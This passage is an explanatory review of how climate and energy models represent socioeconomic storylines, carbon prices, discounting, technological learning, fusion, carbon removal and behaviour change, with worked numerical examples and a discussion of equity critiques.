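| SSP3, regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | 12.6 billion | $20,000 |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Hard | 9.3 billion | $40,000 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easier | 7.4 billion | $140,000 |

The figures are from the first full release in 2017, and later releases revise them. Incomes are rounded and in 2005 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

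Demographers and economists turned the storylines into numbers. In SSP1, countries spend heavily on health and schooling, especially for girls, so birth rates fall quickly. In SSP3, countries turn inward and neglect education, and birth rates in poor countries stay high. Economists then estimated income from the size and education of the workforce, investment, and how quickly poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Modellers add their own figures for technology, including how quickly costs fall as production grows.

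Population and income have to come from the same storyline, because they are multiplied together in calculating emissions. Emissions equal population × income per person × energy used per dollar × CO2 per unit of energy. SSP3 has the most people but the smallest economy. SSP5 has an economy nearly twice the size of SSP1's, so it would have to emit about half as much CO2 per dollar to have the same emissions. An analyst who combined the population of SSP3 with the income per person of SSP5 would get an enormous economy that no storyline explains.

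Translating a storyline into numbers leaves a lot of room for judgement. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues found that most teams simply assign plausible numbers to each part of the storyline, using experts, workshops or published studies. "Steady growth" could mean that income per person grows by 1% a year or by 2%. Over 75 years, the first makes people 2.1 times as rich and the second 4.4 times, so a team's reading of one adjective can double the size of the modelled economy. Publishing each number beside the phrase it stands for is easy and lets readers object to the choice.

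The SSPs contain no new climate policy. A modeller runs an SSP once without an emissions limit to get a baseline, then again with one or more limits, keeping population and income the same.

### What an optimising model does

Many IAMs look for the cheapest way to meet the world's energy needs. The central calculation is:

Minimise the sum, over all years *t*, of (cost of building and running the energy system in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

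subject to two main conditions: supply must meet energy demand in every year, and emissions must stay within a limit. The discount rate, *r*, reduces the weight of later costs. Real models add thousands of further conditions, such as how fast industry can build wind farms, and many let demand respond to prices.

In an invented country that uses 100 million MWh of electricity a year, coal power costs $50 per MWh and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, while wind power costs $68 per MWh and emits none. Without an emissions limit, the model's result is all coal, which costs $5 billion a year and emits 90 million tonnes of CO2. If the government limits emissions to 45 million tonnes, the result is half coal and half wind, which costs $5.9 billion.

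The carbon price is the amount the system would save if the limit were one tonne looser. One more tonne allows 1.11 MWh of coal power (1 / 0.9) to replace wind power, which saves $18 on each MWh, or $20 in total, so the carbon price is $20 a tonne. Charging for carbon directly gives the same answer. At $20 a tonne, coal costs $50 + 0.9 × $20 = $68, the same as wind, and above $20 wind is cheaper.

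The carbon price stays at $20 whether the limit is 80 million tonnes or 10 million, as long as there is enough wind. Suppose the country has sites for only 60 million MWh of wind, and the next clean source costs $104 per MWh. A limit of 27 million tonnes allows 30 million MWh of coal, so the remaining 10 million MWh must come from the expensive source. Allowing one more tonne would let 1.11 MWh of coal replace that source, saving $54 per MWh, so the carbon price rises to $60.

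The carbon price measures only the cost of the last and most expensive tonne saved, so multiplying it by all the tonnes saved, as readers often do, overstates the cost of the policy. In this case that gives $60 × 63 million tonnes, or about $3.8 billion. The policy raises the cost of the system from $5 billion to $6.62 billion, an increase of $1.62 billion, or about $26 per tonne saved.

A carbon price of $60 in a model's results shows how strong policy would have to be at the margin. It doesn't mean that the modellers expect a $60 tax, because building rules, subsidies and bans could produce the same energy system. It is also not an estimate of the damage that a tonne of CO2 does. Huntington (2021), in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, separates IAMs that put a single money value on climate damage and weigh it against the cost of cutting emissions from more detailed models of regions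 and sectors. When a detailed model takes the limit as given, its carbon price depends on that limit and on the cost of technologies, not on the harm done by warming.

### Discounting

The discount rate can change the answer more than any technology assumption. At 5% a year, $100 due in 75 years counts as about $2.6 today, because 1.05 to the 75th power is 38.8. At 2%, it counts as $22.6.

A model with a limit on total emissions over the century can cut a tonne of CO2 now or remove one from the air later. In the toy country, replacing coal with wind costs $20 a tonne today. Suppose that removing a tonne in 75 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5%, that future cost counts as $7.70 today, so the country keeps burning coal and leaves the removal to people not yet born. At 2%, with the same assumptions about wind and CO2 removal, it counts as $68, and the country builds wind farms now.

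The carbon price also depends on the discount rate. If a scenario limits only total emissions over the century, a tonne uses up the same share of the limit in any year, so the cheapest plan has a carbon price that rises at the discount rate. A price of $50 in 2030 would reach $133 in 2050 and about $1,500 in 2100 at a 5% rate, but only $74 and $200 at 2%. An actual model run at 2% would also start from a higher price, because it would cut more emissions early.

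Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, note that high discount rates favour delayed emissions cuts and large-scale CO2 removal, while low, zero or negative rates favour earlier cuts. They call the choice of rate both technical and ethical. The case for a rate near 5% is that investors could earn about that much elsewhere, so money spent on wind farms today forgoes that return. The case for a much lower rate is that harm matters just as much when its victims are born later. Investors' returns are a good guide to what a power company will build, but they can't determine how much weight a government should give the interests of people in 2100.

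A report should therefore state its discount rate and show the main result at a second one. Some reports omit the rate, and Hoffart and colleagues criticize a prominent German study of least-cost emission cuts for doing so.

### Simulation and limited foresight

A pure cost-minimising model switches abruptly. In the toy country it uses no wind at a carbon price of $19 and nothing but wind at $21, if there are enough sites. Real buyers differ in their contracts, locations and habits, so the market changes gradually. A simulation model tries to describe this behaviour with a rule. One common type gives each technology a share that depends on its relative cost, for example:

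Wind's share = 1 / (1 + (cost of wind / cost of coal)^10)

| Carbon price per tonne | Cost of coal per MWh | Wind's share, least cost | Wind's share, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | 0% | 4% |
| $10 | $59 | 0% | 19% |
| $20 | $68 | Any share costs the same | 50% |
| $30 | $77 | 100% | 78% |
| $40 | $86 | 100% | 91% |

The exponent of 10 is invented. In a real model, the modeller would estimate it from past purchases, which assumes that buyers will keep responding as they did. Optimising models have a similar problem. Modellers limit how fast each technology can grow to stop the model from switching technologies overnight, and they base these limits on past experience.

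Other models do not search for a least-cost system. Huntington describes system dynamics models, which represent the energy system as parts that affect one another with delays, and top-down economic models, which put more weight on the whole economy and less on individual technologies. He also warns that optimising behaviour may not match real markets.

Models also differ in how much of the future they take into account. An optimising model that solves all years at once has perfect foresight, so its choices for 2030 already allow for the emissions limit of 2050. In a model that solves one year at a time, the choices for 2030 take no account of later limits. Suppose power from a new coal plant costs $50 per MWh, of which $25 covers fuel and running costs and $25 repays construction over 40 years. If a known limit will close the plant after 10 years, the construction cost has to be spread over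 a quarter of the output. Ignoring interest, power from the plant then costs $25 + 4 × $25 = $125 per MWh, and wind at $68 is the better investment. A year-by-year model still builds the coal plant, because it compares $50 with $68, and has to write the plant off in 2040.

Perfect foresight works well for finding how cheaply a country could reach a target if everyone believed in it and planned for it. Limited foresight is more realistic for estimating what investors will do when they doubt that the target will survive the next election. The difference in cost between the two runs is an estimate of what a credible long-term commitment is worth.

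### Harmonising the output

A model's emissions for its starting year rarely match the latest statistics. The modellers may have used older data or counted different sources of emissions. Harmonisation adjusts the results so that every scenario starts from the same historical value. Otherwise, part of the difference in warming between two scenarios would come from their different starting values.

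Suppose that a model starts an invented country at 95 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, while the national inventory gives 100 million. In the model, emissions fall in a straight line to zero in 2060, which adds up to 1,663 million tonnes. The analyst could correct the path in several ways:

- Multiply the whole path by 100/95. The total becomes 1,750 million tonnes and emissions still reach zero in 2060.
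- Add 5 million tonnes to every year. The total by 2060 becomes 1,838 million tonnes and the country misses its net-zero date.
- Add 5 million tonnes in 2025 and let the correction shrink to nothing by 2040. The total becomes 1,700 million tonnes.

The highest and lowest corrected totals differ by 138 million tonnes, more than the country emits in a year. Multiplying makes sense if the model undercounts everything by about 5%, but it works badly for a path that goes below zero, because it also scales up the CO2 removal. Adding a constant is better if the model leaves out a source that will not shrink, such as an industrial process. Letting the correction fade keeps the modellers' long-run result, which is reasonable if the gap comes from old data.

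Harmonisation hides a model's errors about the recent past, so the original output should stay available. A large correction may mean the model has other errors too. Analysts can also harmonise inputs by giving every model the same population and income, but the models can still produce very different energy systems.

### Missing futures and missing equity

Pereira, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios*, argue that current scenarios mostly reproduce the institutions that caused the problem. Once assumptions about how markets work and how energy use follows economic growth are built into a model's structure, they are hard to change. SSP1 is the only SSP in which adapting and cutting emissions are both easy, and some researchers found that even its storyline was not desirable for nature.

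*Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) finds that most current scenarios follow storylines close to SSP1 and SSP2, two of the five, even though their numbers span wide ranges. Hundreds of runs can therefore give a false impression of variety, because they mostly vary technology and emissions limits within two kinds of society. SSP2 isn't a neutral middle either, since Pachauri and colleagues point out that its income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years.

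The equity criticism starts with the least-cost calculation. Many models apply one carbon price to the whole world, which puts emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, often in poorer regions with weaker institutions to carry them out. A cut that costs $20 a person takes 0.7% of the average income in a country where that income is $3,000, and 0.04% where it is $50,000, but the model counts both as $20. Modelling teams are also concentrated in Europe, North America and Japan, so few of the people who choose these assumptions live where the cuts would hurt most.

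The modellers' reply comes partly from the critics themselves. Keywan Riahi, Elina Brutschin and Caroline Zimm, all at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, co-authored both Pachauri's paper and Pereira's. Modellers often justify the single carbon price as a diagnostic tool that shows where cuts are cheap without deciding who should pay. A single price also avoids pushing emissions into countries with lower prices. Pachauri and colleagues report this defence but object that people sometimes read the results as policy assessments and overlook their implications for fairness. They suggest varying carbon prices or emissions budgets by region. Rich countries could pay for cuts elsewhere, but the transfers would range from a few hundred billion to trillions of dollars, and politicians would fight over them.

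Pachauri and colleagues themselves give the other reply, that models can include fairness if the storyline does. The SSPs don't specify how countries share the effort, so models minimise cost by default. This is correct, but cost minimisation still isn't neutral, because a team that accepts the default has chosen a rule for sharing the effort. Policymakers who read the results as a recommendation will adopt that rule without having discussed it.

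Pereira and colleagues list work that has started to fill the gaps, including scenarios in which poor countries catch up faster, Australian scenarios without economic growth, limits based on what governments can do, and carbon prices that differ between regions. These extensions weaken the objection that the models cannot represent a different society. The stronger objection is that such scenarios are still rare in the collections that inform policy.

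Policymakers can also judge what is fair themselves. The EU's scientific advisory board on climate change compared many model scenarios before it recommended cutting net emissions by 90–95% from 1990 levels by 2040. It asked for deeper cuts than the middle of the scenario range because of Europe's responsibility for past emissions, and called for support to other countries. Someone who disagrees with the target can see which part comes from the models and which from the board's view of fairness.

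Adding a fairness condition to a model does not by itself make its scenarios fair. Some teams now require every region to have enough energy for a decent standard of living. Pachauri and colleagues warn that a cost-minimising model could meet this condition by placing most of the cuts on people just above the minimum, while the richest regions consume as before.

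## Representing technological breakthroughs

A least-cost model needs a cost for each available technology in every year it covers. For solar panels, modellers can start from decades of prices. Fusion power plants would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, but nobody has ever sold electricity from one. Any cost for fusion in 2050 therefore assumes that engineers will succeed in building a commercial plant.

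*Gradual improvement* makes a technology that people already buy a little cheaper or better each year. A *breakthrough* opens a new option, or changes a cost so much that past costs no longer help predict future ones, and it may never happen. The newer magnets for fusion reactors are an example of a breakthrough, because building more reactors with the older type would not have produced them. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *MIT Study on the Role of Fusion in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (2024), the power from each cubic metre of fuel in a magnetic reactor rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, other things equal, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. ITER, an international reactor with the older magnets, needs 840 cubic metres to produce 500 MW of fusion power. SPARC, a design with the newer magnets, should produce 140 MW from a fortieth of that volume,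 which is about 11 times as much per cubic metre.

### Cost paths set from outside

The simplest method is to give the model a cost for each year. The EIA does this in two side cases of its 2026 Outlook. In one, the cost of building zero-carbon power plants stays at its 2025 level. In the other, their construction and fixed running costs fall to 40% below the baseline's by 2050.

Anyone can read and change such a cost path, but the costs do not respond to anything that happens in the model. If a subsidy multiplies the number of geothermal plants tenfold, the next plant costs the same as it would have without the subsidy. The results therefore include the expense of the subsidy but omit one of the main reasons for paying it, which is that building more plants can lower the cost of later ones.

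The EIA (2026) says in its press release that readers can explore assumptions about "technological breakthroughs", but the two cases only speed up or stop gradual improvement. According to the Outlook, the EIA has not optimised its model for experimental technologies such as fusion, on which it has begun a pilot study. The Outlook projects only 7–9 GW of geothermal capacity in 2050, about 1% of US electricity, and notes that newer geothermal methods could add more if their economics change.

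### Learning curves

A learning curve ties the cost of a technology to how much of it the world has built:

Cost = C0 × (X / X0)^(−b)

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, gives the cost of a technology as C = C0 (X/X0)^(−b). Here C0 is the cost today, X0 is the cumulative capacity built so far, C is the cost when cumulative capacity reaches X, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The *learning rate* is the percentage saved per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), so a rate of 20% means that b is about 0.32.

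With a learning rate of 20%, four doublings reduce the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of its original level, compared with 66% at a learning rate of 10%.

| Doublings | Growth in cumulative capacity | Cost left at 10% | Cost left at 20% | Cost left at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 4 times | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| 4 | 16 times | 66% | 41% | 24% |
| 8 | 256 times | 43% | 17% | 6% |

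The assumed starting capacity can affect a technology's projected cost as much as the learning rate does. Suppose a hypothetical technology will reach 160 GW and has a learning rate of 20%. If the modeller counts 10 GW as already built, capacity doubles four times and the cost falls to 41% of its starting level. If the modeller counts only the 1 GW that uses the latest design, capacity doubles 7.3 times and the cost falls to 20%. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which examines machines that make hydrogen from water, lists similar choices. Modellers have to decide whether plants built abroad lower costs at home, whether building one version of a technology makes other versions cheaper, and which components get cheaper. For a new technology, they also cannot measure the learning rate, or can do so only with great uncertainty.

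Modellers often borrow a learning rate from a similar technology. For direct air capture, in which chemical plants remove CO2 from the air, *Emerging clean technologies* (2024) uses the learning rate of sulphur scrubbers, which clean power-plant exhaust. It estimates that if companies build every capture plant planned for 2030, the capital cost will fall by 12–38%, from $2,600 to between $1,600 and $2,300 per tonne of annual capacity. Scrubbers are a sensible comparison, but the largest estimated reduction is still about three times the smallest, after only a few years of learning.

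The learning curve can also test existing cost projections, by showing the learning rate they would require. Bohnlein, Bose and colleagues (2026) did this for fusion in *Too cheap to meter*. They found that projected costs for mature plants average $110–144 per MWh, depending on the design, and that reaching those costs would take a learning rate above 30%, which they call optimistic compared with nuclear fission. Two earlier fusion studies assumed rates of 19% and 10%.

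In *Market Integration Pathways for Enhanced Geothermal Systems in Europe*, Franken, Zeyen and colleagues (2025) asked what learning rate enhanced geothermal systems would need to succeed. These systems make deep, hot rock permeable so that a fluid can pass through it and bring up heat. The team added them to a model of a carbon-neutral Europe and lowered drilling costs step by step. At today's costs, Europe would build 20–30 GW of heat capacity, mostly for district heating. Plants that produce only electricity become competitive when drilling costs fall to about 40% of today's, and the market then grows roughly tenfold.

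The industry would need a learning rate of about 25% at first and 20% later to get from each step to the next. Reaching 40% of today's cost takes about 17 times the starting capacity at a rate of 20%, but more than 400 times at 10%. A gradual fall in cost can therefore have the effect of a breakthrough once it passes a threshold, and a modest error in the assumed learning rate can change whether the projected cost gets there. The model also builds nearly a third less geothermal capacity for electricity when wind and solar are 20% cheaper, even with drilling at a fifth of today's cost.

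Learning also makes a model's results depend on its foresight. In the previous section's invented country, wind power costs $68 per MWh and the next clean source costs $104. At a learning rate of 20%, that source would match wind after slightly less than two doublings. A model with perfect foresight may build the early, expensive plants because its optimization includes the later savings, whereas a model that solves one year at a time leaves those savings out and never builds the plants.

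### Learning from research as well

A learning curve cannot explain how a technology improves before anyone builds it. Some modellers therefore add a second term:

Cost = C0 × (X / X0)^(−b) × (R / R0)^(−c)

R is the stock of knowledge, usually measured by adding up past research spending and subtracting a share each year for knowledge that has gone out of date. The exponent c works like b.

It is difficult to separate the effect of building capacity from the effect of research. Suppose that a technology's cost fell to 41% of its original level while companies doubled cumulative capacity four times and governments doubled the research stock twice. A curve with capacity alone gives a learning rate of 20%. A curve with both terms fits equally well if each doubling of capacity cut the cost by 10% and each doubling of the research stock cut it by 21%. Now suppose that the government subsidises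 another four doublings of capacity and spends nothing more on research. The first curve predicts that the cost will fall to 41% of its level before the subsidy, and the second predicts 66%. Modellers cannot tell from the historical data which curve is right if research and construction grew together, as they often do.

### The case for extending cost trends

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, argued that energy modellers should give these historical trends more weight, partly because earlier models had badly underestimated how quickly solar power would get cheaper. They extended the cost trends of solar power, wind power, batteries and machines that make hydrogen, and combined them with S-shaped adoption curves. They estimated that a fast move away from fossil fuels would be trillions of dollars cheaper than keeping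 the present system, even without counting climate damage.

The argument is strong against scenarios in which cost declines slow for no stated reason, since a modeller who overrides decades of data should explain why. The conclusion about speed also assumes that building more causes costs to fall. If solar panels sold well because they were getting cheaper for other reasons, such as research, building them faster would bring forward less of the saving.

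Later work has both adopted the method and questioned its foundations. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) describes plans to include the S-shaped curves and Wright's law in a model of the economy, so that costs fall as adoption grows. It cites newer research in which global cost trends strongly influence a country's solar power costs but have much less influence on its wind costs. *The structure of technological learning* criticizes experience curves in general for attributing to construction savings that come from several mechanisms. Neither point overturns the result for solar panels, which have a long price record and a world market. The method is of little use for fusion, which has no price record to extend.

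### Backstops and limits on growth

A *backstop* is a technology that the model can use in any quantity at a fixed cost per unit. Modellers add one when they think some technology will be available at that cost but don't know what it will be.

In the invented country, coal power costs $50 and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. Once the sites for wind run out, the clean source at $104 per MWh sets the carbon price at $60 a tonne. If the model also includes a clean backstop at $86 per MWh, that assumed price caps the carbon price at (86 − 50) / 0.9 = $40 a tonne, however strict the emissions limit becomes. A backstop that removes CO2 from the air without limit lets the model meet any emissions target, so a run that includes one is no evidence that the target is feasible.

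Limiting how fast a new technology can grow makes a modelled breakthrough more realistic. One fusion study, for example, capped growth at 26% a year. Under that cap, if the first gigawatt opens in 2035, capacity can reach 32 GW in 2050 and 323 GW in 2060. If it opens in 2045, capacity in 2060 can reach only 32 GW, which is 90% less.

Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fusion Too Late*, reviewed two decades of fusion modelling and found that results depend heavily on caps on how fast plants can be built. In one global study, fusion supplied up to 80% of the world's electricity in 2100 without a cap and about 20% when the world could build no more than 100 GW a year. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) lists reasons to expect a limit even if fusion becomes cheap, including supply chains, permits and finance. But modellers usually base the caps on how fast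 older types of power plant spread, and nobody knows whether fusion will spread at a similar rate.

### Why a breakthrough cannot be averaged

Suppose there is a 20% chance that fusion supplies 500 GW in 2050 and an 80% chance that it supplies nothing. The mean is 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 0 = 100 GW, which is not one of the possible outcomes. A planner who needs 500 GW and relies on the mean will build 400 GW of other plants. The country then has an 80% chance of being 100 GW short and a 20% chance of having 400 GW too much.

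A modeller can represent the uncertainty by letting a technology such as fusion arrive at a random date. If the chance of arrival is 2% in each year from 2031, the chance that fusion has arrived by the end of 2050 is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. The modeller draws many dates, runs the model for each, and reports the runs with and without fusion separately.

Even this can mislead if every run has perfect foresight, because the model then uses the breakthrough date in its decisions from the first year. For example, a hypothetical government could build other clean plants now or wait for fusion, which has a 20% chance of arriving in time. The figures are total costs in billions of dollars.

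| Choice | Fusion arrives (20%) | Fusion does not arrive (80%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build other plants now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait, then build in a hurry if necessary | 600 | 1,300 | 1,160 |
| Perfect foresight | 600 | 1,000 | 920 |

No government can achieve the average of $920 billion, because it would have to know the outcome before choosing. Its best choice is to build now, and waiting is better only if the chance of fusion is above 43%. In a sound model, the government therefore makes the same choice in every run until the year when the uncertainty ends.

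Someone still has to estimate the probability of a breakthrough, and the people who know most about fusion often have a stake in the estimate. IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) reports a claim by the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a developer, that fusion could start supplying the US grid in the early 2030s. Experts in the 2020s have estimated that commercial plants are about 20 years away, compared with more than 50 years in estimates from the early 2000s.

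Spitzer, who also works for a fusion company, and colleagues tried to infer fusion's probability of success from what investors spend. They ran a detailed model of Europe's energy system to 2100 with and without fusion. With their middle cost assumption and plants available from 2035, fusion saved about €253 billion. They estimated public and private investment in fusion for Europe at €42 billion by 2035. If investors are willing to spend the probability of success times the savings, that probability is 42 / 253, or 17%.

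This implied probability depends on the assumed saving as much as on beliefs about fusion. With cheaper plants the saving is almost €2 trillion, so the same €42 billion implies a probability of 2%. For plants that arrive only in 2050, the estimates approach 100%, which the researchers read as confidence that fusion will succeed by then. The simpler explanation is that late fusion has so little value in the model that any investment looks large beside it. Private investors also can't capture all of the energy system's savings, so even optimistic ones would spend less than the full expected value.

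### Fusion as a what-if case

In a what-if case, the modeller assumes that the breakthrough has happened, runs the model with and without it, and reports the difference, so the breakthrough needs no probability. In its fusion study, the MIT Energy Initiative looked for the conditions under which fusion would be commercially viable. *The Role of Fusion in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (2024), a presentation of the study, states that the team does not predict when fusion will arrive, which type will come first or what it will cost.

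In the MIT runs, global emissions fall enough to hold warming to 1.5 °C, and a US fusion plant costs between $2,800 and $11,300 per kW in 2050. Depending on that cost, fusion supplies from under 10% to about 50% of the world's electricity in 2100. At $8,000 per kW in 2050, fusion adds $3.6 trillion to the world economy between 2035 and 2100, discounted at 6% a year. Without discounting, the gain would be about 20 times larger.

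How cheap fusion must be also depends on which technologies it competes with. In New England, fusion has to be $4,000 per kW cheaper to compete if gas plants that capture 95% of their CO2 are available than it otherwise would. In Europe, Spitzer and colleagues found that raising fusion's capital cost by 22.5% cut its share of generating capacity in 2100 from 42.8% to 10.6%. In their runs, delaying fusion by 15 years had only a modest effect on its eventual share but removed most of the savings.

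These conditions are easily left out when results are cited. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid by the 2030s* (2025) reports that the MIT study "projects" 2 TWh of fusion power in 2035, 375 TWh in 2050 and nearly 25,000 TWh in 2100. The sentence does not mention the plant cost on which those figures depend.

The IEA takes the opposite approach and leaves fusion out of its scenarios, while modelling the changing costs of known technologies in detail. This keeps guesses out of the main results but has the same effect as setting the chance of a breakthrough to zero, so each scenario is best read as conditional on no breakthrough happening. The IEA is less strict about CO2 removal, on which its Net Zero scenario relies. A target-driven scenario can include an unproven technology because the goal requires it, but critics object when governments treat that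 requirement as a plan.

### Carbon removal and the excuse for delay

As the discounting example showed, a model that allows CO2 removal later may cut emissions less now. Critics object that a removal technology that exists only in the model is then used to justify real coal plants. Researchers call this *mitigation deterrence*.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, and its government wants to limit the total from then on to 1,500 million. If emissions fall in a straight line, they must reach zero in 2055. If the government counts on removing 500 million tonnes late in the century, it can emit 2,000 million first and reach zero in 2065. The two paths differ little in 2035, when emissions are 67 million tonnes on the first and 75 million on the second. Now suppose engineers conclude in 2045 that large-scale removal will not work. On the slower path, the country has by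 then used its entire allowance and still emits 50 million tonnes a year. On the faster path, it emits 33 million tonnes a year and has 167 million left, enough to reach zero in 2055 as planned.

Governments cannot be sure how much CO2 removal they can count on. In 2024, people removed about 2 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 from the atmosphere, 99.9% of it through forests and other uses of land. All the newer methods together removed around 2 million tonnes. To reach 1 Gt a year by 2050, they would have to grow 500-fold, or by 27% a year for 26 years.

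Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues (2026) used WITCH, an integrated assessment model, to assess the prospects for direct air capture in *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture*. They varied 36 inputs, including plant costs, interest rates, subsidies and a limit on growth, and ran the model 3,000 times under each of two climate policies.

| Result in 2050 | Policy continues at the level of current pledges | Major economies pursue net zero |
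|---|---|---|
| Median removal per year | 0.06 Gt | 0.39 Gt |
| Chance of at least 1 Gt per year | 4% | 6% |
| Approximate total subsidy needed for 1 Gt per year | $3,000 billion | $930 billion |
| Chance that the programme has raised GDP | 6% | 95% |

The growth limit and the size and timing of the subsidies affected the outcome most, while the cost of the capture plants mattered little. Every run that reached 1 Gt had a subsidy that peaked at $425 a tonne or more. The 4% and 6% figures depend on the input ranges the team chose, some of which were ad hoc. The researchers also discarded 417 of the 3,000 runs in the net-zero set because they had no solution. If those runs failed because removal could not grow fast enough, leaving them out makes removal look more successful than it is.

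Despite this objection, modellers have reasonable grounds for including carbon removal. Some emissions, perhaps from aviation and farming, may be very hard to eliminate, and once warming has passed 1.5 °C, it will not fall back below that level by 2100 without removal. Leaving removal out of a model would also be an assumption, and a pessimistic one. Model results that favour delay do not prove that governments delay because of them, which would require political evidence.

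In Chiani and colleagues' model runs, support for capture plants usually pays for itself by 2050 only where governments are also cutting emissions sharply, and households' consumption takes even longer to recover. A government that delays its cuts because it expects removal would therefore also weaken the economic case for removal.

A modeller can measure the delay by running the same target twice, once with removal and once without, and publishing near-term emissions from both. In the invented country, the two runs differ by 8 million tonnes in 2035, and ministers can decide whether to risk relying on removal for that amount. If the run without removal has no solution, the target depends entirely on a technology that may not arrive, and ministers should know that too.

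## Representing changes in behaviour

A country that does not want to rely on carbon removal can also meet a tight emissions limit by using less energy. Its people could drive less, heat fewer rooms or buy electric cars sooner. Modellers know what a wind farm costs, but have much weaker evidence on what would make people change their behaviour. Their methods for representing these changes range from a single number for how demand responds to price to simulations of individual buyers.

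### Price response

*Price elasticity* is roughly the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%. A common formula is:

New demand = old demand × (new price / old price)^elasticity

With an elasticity of −0.3, a 20% price rise multiplies demand by 1.2^(−0.3) = 0.947, a cut of about 5%. The shortcut of multiplying 20% by 0.3 gives 6%, which is close enough for a small change. If the price doubles, however, the formula gives a 19% cut and the shortcut gives 30%.

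A litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kg of CO2, so a carbon price of $60 a tonne adds 14 cents to its price. If petrol costs $1.50 a litre, that is a 9% rise, and by this formula drivers cut their fuel purchases by less than 3%. A model in which only price influences behaviour will therefore usually show that changes in behaviour have little effect.

The response also grows with time. Right after a price rise, people can skip trips, and over fifteen years they can also buy smaller cars or move closer to work. With illustrative elasticities of −0.1 in the first year and −0.6 after fifteen years, the same 20% price rise cuts demand by 2% and then by 10%. A model that uses −0.3 throughout overestimates the first cut and underestimates the second.

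### Changing activity directly, and rebound

Modellers can also set activity levels directly, such as the distance people travel, the floor space they live in, what they eat or how warm they keep their homes. They then have to link each one to energy use or emissions. A home loses heat roughly in proportion to the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature, so if the outdoor temperature averages 5 °C in the heating season, turning the thermostat down from 21 °C to 20 °C cuts heating demand by about 6%. Diet mostly affects farm emissions and land use, so modellers also need a land-use model to represent it.

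For cars, the link is:

Emissions = distance × energy per km × carbon per unit of energy

In an invented country, cars cover 100 billion km a year, use 2.5 megajoules (MJ) per km and emit 70 g of CO2 per MJ, for a total of 17.5 million tonnes a year. If people drive 10% less, emissions fall by 1.75 million tonnes. But if other people then drive more because the roads are emptier, adding back 3 billion of the 10 billion km, the saving shrinks to 1.2 million tonnes, or 7% of the original emissions. This effect, called *rebound*, cancels 30% of the expected saving here. Drivers may also use the money they save on petrol to fly, and this calculation leaves out the emissions from those flights.

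Better technology also causes rebound. If a car uses 20% less fuel per km, each km costs 20% less in fuel. With an elasticity of −0.3, people drive 7% further, so fuel use falls by 14% instead of 20%.

Because the three factors multiply, the emissions saved by driving less depend on the other two. If electric cars and clean power had already cut emissions per km by 80%, the same 10% cut in distance would save 0.35 million tonnes before rebound, instead of 1.75 million. Driving less therefore saves the most while most cars still run on petrol.

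### Perceived costs and different buyers

Least-cost models select equipment that households turn down. Suppose a heat pump costs $3,000 more than a boiler and saves $400 a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth $4,150, so the model selects the heat pump. To match what households do, the modeller can raise the households' discount rate to 20%, which cuts the value of the savings to $1,870, or add a perceived cost of $1,500 for the disruption and the unfamiliar technology.

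A law requiring heat pumps leaves each household about $350 worse off if that $1,500 measures real inconvenience, but $1,150 better off if it reflects a mistaken belief about heat pumps. Sales figures cannot distinguish the two cases, because households refuse the heat pump in both.

Splitting consumers into groups can also change the result. Suppose an electric car pays off for anyone who drives more than 12,000 km a year. A third of drivers cover 20,000 km and the rest cover 5,000, so the average is 10,000. Nobody buys an electric car in a model with one average driver, but a third of drivers do in a model with two groups, and they account for two-thirds of the distance driven.

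### The Low Energy Demand scenario

*A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 degrees C target* (Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to build a whole scenario from the demand side. In the scenario, the world uses 245 exajoules (EJ) of final energy in 2050, about 40% less than around 2020, even though population and incomes grow. At the time, Grubler, Wilson and colleagues knew of no global scenario with lower demand.

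The researchers started from an older efficiency scenario, raised the level of services that people in poorer countries receive, and then worked out how to supply those services with less energy. In the new scenario, home floor space converges on 30 square metres per person worldwide. Builders in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, renovate 3% of homes a year, double the previous rate. Smartphones replace many separate devices. City cars carry 25% more people and run 75% longer each day, so half as many cars provide the same travel.

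| Service | Change in activity, 2020–2050 (North / South) | Change in energy use (North / South) | Energy use in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling homes | +6% / +63% | −74% / −79% | 16 EJ |
| Household devices | +79% / +175% | −25% / +54% | 41 EJ |
| Passenger travel | +29% / +122% | −60% / −59% | 27 EJ |
| Public and commercial buildings | +49% / +77% | −64% / −82% | 8 EJ |
| Industry | −42% / −12% | −57% / −23% | 107 EJ |
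| Freight | +109% / +75% | −28% / −12% | 27 EJ |

The rest is 10 EJ for international ships and planes and 8 EJ in reserve for services that do not yet exist. Activity falls only in industry, because people share goods and keep them longer. Most of the saving therefore comes from better buildings, vehicles and equipment, and less from people going without. The accepted manuscript gives inconsistent figures for travel in the North, with a 29% rise in its results and a 20% fall in its list of assumptions.

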